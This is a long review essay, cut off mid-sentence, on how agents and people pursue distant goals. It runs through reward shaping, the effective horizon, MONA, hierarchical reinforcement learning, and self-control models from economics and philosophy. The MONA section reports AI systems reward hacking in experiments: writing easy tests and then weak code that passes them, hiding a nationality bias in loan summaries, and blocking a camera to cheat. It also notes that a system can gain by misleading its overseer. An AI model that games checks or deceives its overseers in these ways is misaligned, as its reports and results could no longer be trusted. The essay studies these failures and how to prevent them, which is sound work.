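Someone who knows how to reach a goal can give a learner extra rewards for steps toward it. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a program that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. The program was rewarded for moving closer but not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

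Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. Then, for each step from s to s′, add

F = 0.9 Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without a discount, the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero, so riding in circles earns nothing (Brown University course slides, 2024).

On the chain, let the potentials be the values 8.1, 9 and 10, with 0 for the end of the trip. At A, the two options now score

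step to B: 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0

stop: 5 + 0 − 8.1 = −3.1

A myopic program, which counts only the reward for the present step, picks the step to B. The later steps also score 0, and the program reaches the goal without comparing anything beyond its next step.

The theorem holds for any potentials, including bad ones. Along every route from A to an end, the potentials of the states in between cancel out, and the discounted extra rewards add up to −8.1. Every plan loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless one knows more about the task, any other change to the rewards apart from simple rescaling may favour a worse plan.

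This guarantee covers a program that adds up its rewards to the end, but not a myopic one. If the potential of B is 5 instead of 9, the step to B scores 0.9 × 5 − 8.1 = −3.6, and the myopic program stops at A. A program that added up the rewards over the whole route would still go on to the goal. Good potentials can therefore replace foresight, but whoever supplies them must already have worked out most of the answer.

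### When a short lookahead is enough

Without such help, the lookahead a program needs depends on the task. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) mapped every state of 155 environments taken from Atari games, other video games and simple grid worlds. In about two-thirds of them, a program can play perfectly by always taking the step that would give the best average result if it acted at random from then on.

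The rule fails in a variant of the chain where B and C also offer a way to quit with nothing. Random moves from B reach the goal a quarter of the time, so the step to B scores ¼ × 8.1, or about 2, and the program takes the 5 instead. If the program also plans the choice at B and moves at random only from C, the score rises to ½ × 8.1 = 4.05, still less than 5. It has to plan all three steps to get the full 8.1.

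The *effective horizon* turns this into a measure. Imagine a planner that tries every sequence of *k* actions, follows each with *m* random continuations to the end of the game, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. If there are *n* possible actions at each step, the effective horizon is

H = k + logₙ m

for the choice of *k* that makes H smallest, where *m* is large enough to give the planner at least an even chance of finding the best way to play. In a game of T steps, the planner needs T² × nᴴ steps of experience. In the worst case, learning takes roughly T × nᵀ.

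If only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, H is about as large as T, and looking a few steps ahead is useless. H is small when every correct action earns something, even if all the rewards arrive at the end of the game, because the random continuations run to the end and include them. A short lookahead is therefore enough when a good step now improves the average result even if later play is random. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, H is at most 10.2. Two standard learning algorithms solved it within 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives more than 10²⁵ steps.

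Across the environments, predictions from H had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 with the amount of experience the two algorithms needed, higher than those for any of the four other bounds Laidlaw and colleagues tried. H was worse at predicting how much reward shaping would help, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.35. For one algorithm, an older measure reached 0.70.

That work covered only environments without randomness. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added a 25 per cent chance that the game would repeat the previous action. The crude rule still achieved at least 95 per cent of the best possible result in more than half of the environments. The paper also introduced a learning algorithm that plans only a few steps beyond random play. The algorithm matched the two standard algorithms in 85 per cent of the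 environments that both could solve, and it never succeeded where both failed.

One reader, commenting on the AI researcher Richard Ngo's blog post *On Goal-Models* (2026), found this finding less surprising than it sounds. The standard algorithms start by acting at random, so they first learn the values of random play and do well wherever those values are good enough. The finding might not hold for a different way of exploring. Another commenter compared markets with tribute to a king. Whether tribute brings a benefit depends on how that particular king responds, but someone who sells at the market price can treat most buyers alike. If the comparison is right, people can change their surroundings to reduce how far ahead they must look to reach a goal.

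### An overseer's foresight

A program that pursues distant rewards well can do harm if the rewards are slightly wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), in which an overseer supplies the foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it until the task ends. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of the task. The overseer judges the action without seeing how it turns out, so if she can't see why it would help, the system earns no approval for taking it, even if it would have led to a large reward later.

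Farquhar and colleagues describe the approval in MONA as a kind of reward shaping. Potential-based shaping leaves the best plan unchanged, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which nobody wants the best plan under the reward. The paper calls such a plan *multi-step reward hacking* when it takes at least two steps, none of which earns the reward on its own.

The MONA paper tests the method on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA and the same rewards, the model earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, more thorough tests.

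In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model's summaries didn't mention nationality, but they described the same finances in gloomier terms for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions reflected this difference. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model did much worse and the MONA model was unaffected. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

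The last task was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned a point, and the game ended when the camera detected the box. A program could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. A program that optimised one step at a time, with accurate approval scores, pushed in one box as intended. When it optimised over more steps, it learned to block the camera. Adding noise to the approval scores made the one-step program less reliable, but a somewhat longer horizon made up for this without leading it to cheat.

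The approval must not depend on results. When approval in the loan task depended on the decisions that a fixed copy of a model later made, the hidden signals about nationality returned.

MONA also rules out some good plans. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The method doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor in other ways. Their language-model tasks also had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence of how the method would work on a long project.

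Abram Demski uses the term *partial agency* for systems that optimise through some of their effects on the world and ignore others. For example, a forecasting program should predict events accurately without steering them to match its predictions. MONA is meant to impose a similar restriction over time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their model, ordinary training gives a system an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. The system can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

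The proof is about what training rewards, but a system's behaviour may extend beyond that. Language models that learn to predict one word at a time still write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues also cite an earlier warning from Ngo that a system trained myopically might learn to optimise for itself.

During training, the overseer holds the long-term goal, just as the owner of the empty house held the goal of keeping the pipes intact. Afterwards, the system can continue without her because training has built her judgement into it. The writer's editor can play a similar role to the overseer by telling the writer which chapters are worth continuing before anyone knows how the book will sell.

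### Slower levels that set targets for faster ones

Values help a process choose among its available steps. A slower process can also give a faster one a target. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, credits George Miller and colleagues, and arguably William Powers, with returning goals to the centre of psychology in 1960. Powers later described behaviour as a hierarchy of feedback loops, each of which compares a perception with a target. The lowest loops act by moving muscles, and the others act by setting targets for the loops below them. In the same way, the writer's intention to finish the book could steer her fingers through her intention to write the next paragraph, even though the processes that move her fingers need no information about the book.

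Powers studied the faster loops with tracking tasks. A person moves a handle to keep a cursor on a mark while a computer pushes the cursor off course. The person can see only where the cursor ends up, not the disturbance, yet their hand movements mirror the disturbance almost exactly. A simple feedback loop reproduces those movements closely. In a later version, the experimenters reversed the effect of the handle without warning. People pushed the wrong way for a fraction of a second, making the error worse, and then switched direction. This suggests that a slower process was adjusting the faster one. The result is good evidence for two levels that work within seconds of each other, but it can't show that the same arrangement extends to a three-year plan.

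Reinforcement learning has a similar device, the *option*, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined as a course of action with three parts: the states in which it can begin, a rule for acting while it lasts, and a condition for ending it. "Go to the archive" might begin at home, include catching a bus, and end at the archive door. A program that chooses among options still makes one choice at a time, but each choice can cover many steps. On a chain of 4,096 states, with options that cross 64 states each, value would have to pass back through 64 choices instead of 4,096.

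Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested a related two-level design on four tasks with simulated robots. The upper level receives the final goal, draws several candidate subgoals from a model of what the recorded robots did next, and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. The lower level receives only the subgoal and chooses the movements. Each method trained on up to a billion recorded steps. On the hardest task, moving eight cubes, all four standard one-level methods failed completely, while splitting the choices between two levels brought some success. Only the researchers' own method, which used two levels for both choosing and valuing, made real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't fully solve them all.

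Subgoals may help because a distant goal gives little guidance about the next movement. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes how the signal connecting a program's choices with its goal weakens as the goal gets further away, so that the program comes to depend on irrelevant features of its situation. A subgoal only a few steps away gives a clearer signal. The writer's stand-in for the unfinished book could come from a slower process that sets such subgoals, turning the book into an outline and the outline into a task for this morning.

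### Goals without a top level

A hierarchy still needs something to set its highest target. Park and colleagues gave their robots the final goal themselves. Powers placed general principles high in his hierarchy, and above them ideas of whole systems, including a person's idea of who she is. Barandiaran and Rama argue instead for a *heterarchy*, a network in which goals serve one another as means and ends but no goal ranks above all the others. The writer might write to earn money, for example, and earn money to have time to write.

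They model this network on the body. The heart and lungs depend on each other, which is why we can say that either is working well or badly. Habits, they argue, form a similar network. A single habit is like a riverbed, which guides the water and deepens as the water flows through it. When many habits come to depend on one another, an action can succeed by supporting the others or fail by damaging them. No part has to aim to keep the whole network going, even though that might look like a top goal.

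Barandiaran and Rama call behaviour purposeful only if it begins in relation to a goal, adjusts when something interferes, and ends in a way that makes sense for the goal. An agent can meet the last condition by recognising success, persisting, or giving up coherently.

Barandiaran and Rama apply this to the *A-not-B error*, which Jean Piaget observed in infants of around nine months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and each time the infant finds it. Then the adult hides it in place B while the infant watches, and the infant reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant meets all three conditions, so the reach is a real mistake rather than a reflex, and they attribute it to poor coordination between the infant's goals and the actions that usually serve them. Experiments by Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues fit this explanation well. Infants who sat for the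 trials at A and stood for the trials at B made the error much less often, which suggests that a bodily habit was partly responsible.

The error shows that a practised action can defeat the goal it normally serves. But it doesn't rule out a top level, because a defender of Powers could say that "get the toy" is the highest goal and that it sent down an outdated location. Stronger evidence against a top level would be behaviour shaped jointly by several goals, none of which controls the others.

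In Hommel's theory, people store records of actions together with their effects. These records compete, and the one that best matches a person's current criteria is selected. The criteria come from bodily drives, acquired needs such as achievement, and short-term instructions, and they work on different timescales. Behaviour that seems to serve one goal may therefore be a compromise, and it need not be coherent. Hommel warns that the single goal may exist mainly in the observer's head. He also cites evidence that people represent an action's effects before they act, since they start a movement sooner when its expected effect matches it, for example in position. But that evidence concerns effects that follow almost immediately.

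A writer with no overarching goal could still finish her book, as long as her need for money, her wish for recognition and her habit of starting at nine kept bringing her back to it. For three years, an observer could predict her behavior by assuming that she meant to finish it. But nobody could give her a different purpose by altering one setting, and she might lose this one if a better-paid job meant she no longer needed the book for money.

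### Steering towards a wanted world

In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo proposes a different account of what a goal is, though he says the idea is still not fully formed. A *goal-model* is like a person's model of the world, except that it represents how she wants the world to be. He contrasts it with a utility function, which is "global but shallow" because it scores every possible world but usually depends on a few simple features, such as how much people consume. Goal-models are instead "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how every part of a cathedral should fit together, yet be unable to say how good a very different cathedral would be, or what risk of failure she would accept for a better one.

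Ngo suspects that such models consist of many smaller ones that partly disagree. He compares this to a parliament, where the bargaining that leads to laws is more interesting than the fact that it produces them. He wants to explain how the smaller models reach agreement mostly through local adjustments, which would suit a heterarchy better than a chain of command.

People pursue a goal-model by steering. A rocket with a fixed target steers by repeatedly checking and correcting its course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo relates this to Demski's distinction between two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a process tries out or compares several candidates and keeps the best. In *control*, it has only one attempt and must guide it as it happens. Ngo thinks steering works best near the goal, as when a chief executive keeps a company growing steadily.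 A student who hopes to become a chief executive is so far from her goal that she first has to select a plan.

Ngo suggests that people select plans that fit their idea of themselves, such as "I'm successful", and that maintaining this idea is itself a form of control. On this view, control guides selection rather than following it. When a commenter asked where these identities come from, the reply was that new ones fit earlier ones, and that the earliest depend on what the brain's chemistry once rewarded, although a firmly held identity can later withstand a great deal of pain. If that is right, reward learning helped to produce the goal-model, even if it no longer directs that model.

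Another commenter objected that the student's choice of career is already control in Demski's sense, because she can follow only one career and has to predict how it will go. A coach who watched a dancer perform six dances and chose one for the competition would be closer to selection, but would still have to guess what the judges will like. On this view, selection and control differ in how much one has to predict.

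Another comment described programs that act from a goal without a utility function. They learn from records of behaviour to predict what somebody who reached a given outcome would have done. This works reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to succeed. Suppose 90 of 100 recorded travellers took the bus, and 54 of them arrived on time. The other 10 took the train, and 9 of them arrived on time. The train is the better choice, since 90 per cent of its passengers were on time, against 60 per cent for the bus. But 54 of the 63 punctual travellers took the bus, so a program that copies punctual travellers will usually take the bus.

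Steering also requires a way to tell which direction leads closer to the goal, and resemblance to the goal is not always a good guide. Before masons build a stone vault, carpenters fill the space with a timber frame, which makes the building look less like the finished cathedral until they take it down. An architect who approved only changes that brought the building closer to her picture of the finished cathedral would never approve the frame. To approve it, she has to estimate the value of a half-built cathedral with a frame in it, which is the same kind of estimate that gave the unrewarded step to B a value of 8.1.

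## Plans and bargains that bind a series of short-lived selves

A person can know exactly what a distant goal is worth to her and still give it up when something pleasant comes close. The economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk described people who can't refuse a cigar their doctor has forbidden, even though they know it will do them more harm than the small pleasure is worth. Estimating the harm and the pleasure more accurately wouldn't help them, because they give the future less weight with the cigar in front of them than they did an hour earlier. One way to study such a person is to treat her as a series of deciders, each in charge for a short time, and to ask what could make the series serve a goal that takes years.

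Robert Strotz concluded in 1955 that a person who reviews her plan later will stick to it only if she discounts the future at a constant rate. Otherwise she will want to change it, and if she foresees this, she may bind herself in advance. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, found a gap in this account. Suppose a man prefers fish to meat at three in the afternoon but always prefers meat by dinner time. If he shops at three, it isn't obvious that he should commit himself to fish for dinner. A man who always orders too much when he is hungry has a better reason to phone in his order at three, because he thinks ordering that much is a mistake.

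### A planner and many doers

Shefrin and Thaler represent that judgement by adding a farsighted *planner* to the series of short-lived deciders, whom they call *doers*. Shefrin (2025) describes the published version, Thaler and Shefrin (1981), as the first formal economic model to divide a single decision-maker into two systems. Doer *t* controls only what the person consumes in period *t* and cares only about the satisfaction Zₜ from it. The planner consumes nothing and ranks whole lives by a function of all the doers' satisfactions, V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T). Unless restrained, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend the money at once.

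The planner can restrain the doers in several ways, each with drawbacks. She can remove options, for example by joining a pension scheme that she can't leave, or by telling her crew to tie her to the mast, as Ulysses did before he heard the Sirens. This takes little further effort and leaves the doers free to enjoy whatever they still have. But it usually requires outside help and can't easily allow for legitimate exceptions.

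The planner can instead change a doer's incentives. Shefrin and Thaler's example is guilt, which makes each unit of consumption less enjoyable until the doer chooses to stop. The drawback is that the person also gets less pleasure from what she does consume. Some college basketball players preferred a more pleasant incentive, and asked for a clause in their professional contracts that would pay them $10,000 as soon as they graduated, so that part of the reward for studying would come sooner.

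The planner can also change what the doers know or notice. Just writing down everything they eat may lead dieters to eat less. Ulysses put wax in his crew's ears instead of tying them up because they needed their hands free to row.

Employers use similar methods. The owner of a bank may judge loan applicants better in an interview than a scoring formula would. But if she hires someone else to do the interviews, she may switch to the formula, because a careless employee doesn't bear the losses. Shefrin and Thaler think that personal rules should likewise be simple and have almost no exceptions, since a doer who gets to judge whether a rule applies can easily decide that it doesn't. Even the planner needs a doer to sign the form to join a savings plan, which may be why some Christmas savings clubs gave new members a free gift.

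The evidence for the model comes mostly from saving, to which Thaler and his colleagues later applied it (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017). On a simple version of the standard theory, someone who has to pay into a pension will cut her other saving by the same amount. Shefrin and Thaler predict a smaller cut, because saving through a pension takes no self-control. In a 1965 study by Philip Cagan, households with pensions saved more in other ways too. Alicia Munnell reanalysed the more reliable part of his data and found that pension members' other saving was lower by less than 1 per cent of their income, a difference that could be due to chance. Both results fit the model. But thrifty people may choose employers that offer pensions, and the tax advantages of pensions may affect how much people save.

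A survey in Denver may show that people restrain themselves with rules. Researchers asked people how large a bonus they would want today instead of $100 in a year. The answers implied average discount rates of 36 to 122 per cent a year, depending on the group and the question. Most people thought they could borrow at 5 to 20 per cent, yet about four-fifths said they wouldn't borrow $1,000 in cash at the rate they expected to pay. Shefrin and Thaler suggest that these people had a rule against borrowing that didn't cover an unexpected bonus, so their answers about the bonus revealed their impatience. The researchers who ran the survey concluded that interviews exaggerate impatience, and the data don't settle which explanation is right.

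### A second self or a cost of restraint

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, replace the planner with a long-run self who wants the same things in each period as the short-run selves. The selves differ only in that the short-run ones ignore the future. In each period, the long-run self chooses how much self-control to use, and the short-run self then acts. Self-control reduces both selves' enjoyment. In the simplest version, the reduction is γ times the gap in enjoyment between the most tempting option and the one the person takes.

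Take someone who lives off her wealth, has no other income, and enjoys spending in proportion to its logarithm. The share of her wealth that she keeps in each period is then

a = δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

where δ is how much the next period counts relative to this one. If δ is 0.9 and self-control costs nothing, she keeps 90 per cent. If γ is 5, she keeps only 60 per cent, because more restraint would cost more than it was worth even to her long-run self.

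She does better if she can decide how much to spend while she is somewhere with nothing to buy, such as a bank. There, the short-run self doesn't care how much cash she takes out for later, so the long-run self can set the evening's pocket money with almost no effort. She withdraws 10 per cent of her wealth, spends it all in a nightclub, and saves as much as someone with no self-control problem. If she knows that the nightclub has a cash machine that will give her $300, she brings $300 less, provided she meant to bring at least that much. But if she unexpectedly wins a small sum there, she spends all of it.

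The model also explains why people make patient plans and then break them. A person choosing between one unit next period and two units the period after picks the two, because neither reward is available now. When the next period comes and she can have one unit immediately or two a period later, she may take the one.

If the short-run self is completely myopic, the results depend too much on how long a period is. If a period lasts a day, a cake at teatime can tempt her at breakfast. If it lasts a minute, the cake can't tempt her until the minute she could eat it. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) shows that this problem goes away if the short-run self looks a little further ahead.

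Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under the assumptions of their 2006 model, the selves together behave exactly like one person who maximises her long-run enjoyment minus the cost of self-control. They find talk of several selves suggestive, but accept that the model could equally describe a single self with two interacting subsystems. We therefore can't infer from someone's choices alone that she contains a further agent who holds her long-term goals. Fudenberg and Levine also cite experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist when another task occupied their minds, and scans that link impulsive and planned choices to different brain areas. These findings suggest that restraint draws on a limited capacity, which need not be an agent.

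### Bargaining without a planner

The psychiatrist George Ainslie leaves out the planner. In his view, a person contains only competing interests, some in near rewards and some in more distant ones, and a long-range interest prevails only if it outweighs the others at the moment of choice. He wants to explain how someone can resist a temptation that is right in front of her without any extra source of willpower.

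His explanation starts from the shape of discounting. Suppose the value of a reward of amount A after a delay of D days is

V = A / (1 + D)

A reward of 55 now is worth 55, while 100 tomorrow is worth 50, so she takes the 55. Five days earlier, the same rewards were worth 55/6 = 9.2 and 100/7 = 14.3, so she would have chosen the 100. Her preference reverses because value falls steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. If value halved every day instead, she would prefer the 55 however far in advance she chose.

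Now suppose she faces the same choice three times, two days apart, and decides all three at once. The totals are

smaller rewards: 55 + 18.3 + 11 = 84.3

larger rewards: 50 + 25 + 16.7 = 91.7

Today's choice alone still favours the smaller reward by 5, but the later choices, seen from today, favour the larger reward by 12.3, which is enough to reverse the decision. If a reward's value halved with each day of delay, adding more choices would never reverse the decision, because the smaller reward would be ahead in every pair. Ainslie's deciders must also care about the future, if only a little, because someone who cared only about today would compare 55 with nothing, however many choices were in the bundle.

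She can still make each of the three choices separately, on its day. Valued today, the best outcome would be to take the 55 now and the larger rewards afterwards, which comes to 96.7, so "just this once" is very appealing. She has a reason to resist only if giving in today makes it likely enough that she'll give in again. Suppose that resisting today guarantees that she resists later, while giving in today leads, with probability *q*, to giving in both other times. Giving in is then worth 96.7 − 12.3*q*, so she should resist only if *q* is above about 0.41.

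Shefrin and Thaler discuss this idea as Ainslie's "private side bet". One doughnut makes no visible difference to a dieter's weight, but she may believe that eating it will end her diet. Shefrin and Thaler think she could be right, because restraint gets easier with practice and a good habit is easily broken. On this account, the long-term goal is a rule shared by a series of deciders with shorter views. Each decider follows the rule because of what it expects later ones to do, and no part of the person has to supervise the rest.

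Researchers have tested the arithmetic on rats and people. In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) let eight rats choose between immediate sugar water and a delayed reward. Each press delivered the chosen reward once in one condition and three times in a row in the other. The rats tolerated delay better when the reward was repeated. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so the effect doesn't depend on making them.

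Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, asked 252 adults to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until each person found the two about equally good. They also offered the same totals in three or nine instalments. Keeping the totals fixed mattered because people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Bundling the rewards this way made people willing to wait longer, especially with nine instalments. Chance alone would produce a result like this less than once in a thousand tries. The effect was close to what a hyperbolic curve predicted from each person's choices about single rewards, but the study couldn't establish that the predicted and observed effects were equivalent.

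Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains in Cigarette Smokers*, found a similar effect in 302 smokers, some of whom chose between gains and others between losses. Both groups gave more weight to later outcomes when the choices were bundled, but the effect was stronger for losses. The money in both experiments was hypothetical.

In all these experiments, one choice fixed the whole series, so nobody had to keep a bargain with herself later. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* describes two studies that came closer to testing such a bargain, one by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello and the other by Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues. In both, people faced the same choice several times, days or weeks apart. One group chose freely each time, another had to let their first choice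 stand for the whole series, and a third chose freely but was told at the start that their first choice would usually predict their later ones. Being told this made people more patient, but being forced to choose for the whole series had a larger effect.

The third group's result is the best support for Ainslie, because the suggestion changed neither the options nor the payments. But the suggestion may also have hinted at what the experimenters hoped to see. Three of the four bundling experiments in the review found an effect.

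### Intentions that settle what comes later

Philosophers of action tend to start from a person carrying out plans rather than one fighting temptation. Ferrero (2022), in *Introduction to Part 7* of a handbook on agency, points out that people can think about next year but act only now. To do something next year, they must either set causes in motion today or rely on themselves to act when the time comes. Michael Bratman's theory of *planning agency* explains how they can rely on themselves.

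Suppose a woman decides in January to walk across Spain in May. From then on, she asks how to get there rather than whether to go. She doesn't seriously consider a job that starts in April, because it conflicts with the plan. Her intention settles what she will do later and filters the options she considers in the meantime. Ferrero adds that plans guide and sustain the action once it begins, and can help people resist temptation.

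Bratman's planner, unlike Shefrin and Thaler's, is the whole person. An intention is one of her states, and it can influence what she does for months because it normally stays the same. Computer scientists have built such intentions into IRMA, a design for planning programs that lets them vary how readily a program revises its plans. An intention in such a program is a stored item that an engineer can find and change, so an intention can have a location and also cause behavior.

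It is harder to say why the woman should keep to her plan if by May she would rather stay at home. Bratman thinks she can reconsider and still go, if she recognises that her reluctance is temporary and doesn't represent what she wants in the longer term. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, whose work Ferrero summarises, asks why she should care about that in May. If rationality means serving the values one has now, an earlier self has no obvious authority over a later one. Bratman compares a person's cooperation with herself over time to a string quartet playing together, but the comparison helps only if the woman still values the walk in May.

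In *What good is a diachronic will?*, Ferrero (2008) distinguishes several ways of acting towards a distant result. Someone who lights a fuse needs no further intention, because the rest happens without her. A driver compares two highways to the same city and picks one. After that, she only has to stay in her lane and follow the traffic. She considered the whole journey when she chose, but while driving she responds to what is in front of her, much as a bacterium follows a gradient. Building a stone arch is different, because the parts have to fit together in the end. If the builders stop before they place the keystone, the arch may collapse.

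Ferrero calls an activity *internally unified* when at each moment the agent acts out of an appreciation of the whole and continues to find it worth doing. Someone who tricks or bribes her later selves into helping doesn't meet this condition. Most of the tools Shefrin and Thaler list would therefore impose unity only from outside, even if the person completed everything she had planned.

The condition seems too strict if taken literally, because a mason cutting a stone may go all morning without thinking about the arch. Ferrero allows her to follow an earlier plan without working it out again, if she uses it critically. But then, while things go well, she may behave just like a driver following the traffic. The difference should appear when something goes wrong. If a stone is the wrong size, a mason who understands the arch will know which other stones to change.

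### The self-torturer

Tenenbaum argues that the intentions Bratman describes are unnecessary, because an extended action already imposes the same requirements. A woman who is baking a cake refuses to help a friend move house, even during a pause when she is listening to the radio. She doesn't need a separate intention about the next hour to refuse, because baking the cake already rules out anything that would prevent her from finishing it.

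Suppose a woman wants to bake a cake this evening but also enjoys listening to the radio. One more millisecond of listening will never make the difference between a good cake and a bad one, so at each moment she may prefer to keep listening. If she always acts on that preference, she will never bake the cake. Tenenbaum concludes that a person can act rationally at every moment of an evening and still act irrationally over the evening as a whole.

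He defends this with a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A scientist permanently fits a woman with a device that gives her electric shocks. She receives $100,000 each time she turns it up a setting, but she can never turn it down. She can barely tell one setting from the next, if at all, so the money always seems worth another step. At the highest settings, she is in agony and would gladly give back everything she has earned to get rid of the device.

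An economist might say that she should find the best setting and stop there. Suppose the pain at setting *n* is as bad for her as losing 500*n*² dollars. Her net gain is then

100,000*n* − 500*n*²

which is highest at setting 100, where it is $5 million. The step to 101 would bring another $100,000 but add pain worth $100,500, so a planner should forbid it.

Tenenbaum objects that no such last setting exists. Suppose the woman has never seen the device, but her back already hurts as much as setting 100 would. Somebody offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that would raise her pain to that of setting 101, a change she can't feel. The economist's formula implies that she must refuse, which seems absurd. So the reason to stop at 100 must come from that step's place in the whole series, not from the step alone.

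The economist can reply that the steps must do some harm, since together they lead to agony, and that a loss of $500 is too small for us to detect by intuition. This reply is reasonable if the woman's pain has an exact price. Tenenbaum denies that it does, because the woman wants a comfortable enough life, and that end sets no exact limit. She is permitted to stop at many settings, even though she would prefer to take the next step, but she must stop at one of them before it is too late.

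The puzzle also shows a limit to Ainslie's explanation, which relies on hyperbolic discounting, because the woman can go wrong without discounting the future at all. Treating all the steps as one choice would help her see that "always go up" is a terrible policy, but it wouldn't tell her where to stop. She would need a clear line, such as setting 50, so that crossing it would give her reason to expect that she'd cross the next one too. An intention to stop at 50, of the kind Bratman describes, would also give her a stopping point, though at 50 she could still ask why one more imperceptible step should matter.

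Tenenbaum accepts that real people often need such lines, and calls them *intermediate policies*. Someone with a long project may set herself 2,000 words a week or work from nine to seven. A stricter policy makes it harder to mismanage the project, but may also keep her indoors on a rare fine day. He thinks a perfectly rational person wouldn't need the policy, because she would do enough work over the whole period without it.

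### What could tell these accounts apart

Tenenbaum holds that a long-term purpose is the form of a whole activity, and that smaller acts are part of the activity because they serve that purpose. This is a claim about what makes conduct rational, and it doesn't imply that a year-long activity causes each movement within it. What a person does over a year still consists of what she does at each moment, so a planner, a personal rule or a stored intention could be the mechanism by which she carries out such an activity. Tenenbaum's account competes with accounts of these mechanisms only when they are all meant to explain what causes her to act.

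An experiment could separate costly self-control from Ainslie's bargain by offering people a tempting choice that they believe they'll never face again and don't see as a test of their character. This would remove the link between choices that the suggestion experiments added. If a long-run self restrains people, they should still show some restraint. If their restraint depends on today's choice predicting later ones, they should take whichever reward looks better on its own. Keeping people busy with another task would be less informative, because it might weaken a long-run self's control but could also make them forget about the later choices.

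To test whether an intention has an effect of its own, researchers would have to change the plan without changing what the person wants. They could randomly assign people to one of two equally attractive routes to a goal, then make the other route slightly better halfway through. If people keep to their route even when they would lose nothing by switching, and do so more often than people who made no plan, the intention is probably part of the reason.

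Researchers could test Tenenbaum's view that people procrastinate partly because their ends are vague, and not only because they discount the future. If he is right, people who care as much about next month as about today should still put off a project with no exact standard or deadline, and precise weekly targets should help them. If hyperbolic discounting were the only cause, these people would have no reason to procrastinate.

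## How intended and resulting outcomes come apart

The writer may finish her book and find it isn't the one she meant to write. Small mistakes may have piled up over three years, or she may have kept up her weekly word count at the expense of the argument. Her agent, her editor and the sales department may each have asked for a sensible change, and together the changes may have produced a book none of them wanted. Or she may have changed her mind about what she wanted the book to be while she was writing it.

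### Errors that add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so a process with nearly perfect parts fails almost two times out of three.

Most errors push a task slightly off course rather than ruining it at once. Suppose someone is trying to follow a line across a beach in thick fog, and at each step a random error with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 moves her left or right. The variances of independent errors add, so after 100 steps the variance of her position is 100, and she is typically about 10 units from the line.

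Now suppose the fog lifts enough for her to see the line. At each step, she corrects half of her current error before the next random error arrives. Halving an error divides its variance by four, so her variance *v* settles where

v = v/4 + 1

which gives v = 4/3, or about 1.33. She typically stays a little over 1 unit from the line, whether she takes 100 steps or 10,000. To do as well over 100 steps by careful walking alone, she would have to make each error almost nine times smaller. Over 10,000 steps, she would have to make it 87 times smaller.

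Her corrections can be crude. If her judgement of where the line is also has an error of variance 1, the variance of her position only rises to 1.67. If a slight limp carries her 0.1 units to the left at every step, she ends up 10 units off after 100 steps without correction, but only 0.2 units off with it. Over long distances, correcting towards the goal therefore matters more than having precise parts.

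This holds only if she can detect an error and undo it. A sculptor who knocks the nose off a statue can't put the marble back, so the first calculation applies to her. Checking still helps if a failed step can be repeated. If a checker catches and repairs nine failures in ten, the chance of completing the 100-step task rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

### Long tasks made of short calls

Researchers can watch errors add up in language-model agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly. On each call, the program gives the model the record of the task so far, then carries out the action the model returns. A task can go on for hours even though each call may last only seconds.

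Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, first work out what constant accuracy would imply. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never repairs a mistake, its chance of a flawless run falls to one half after

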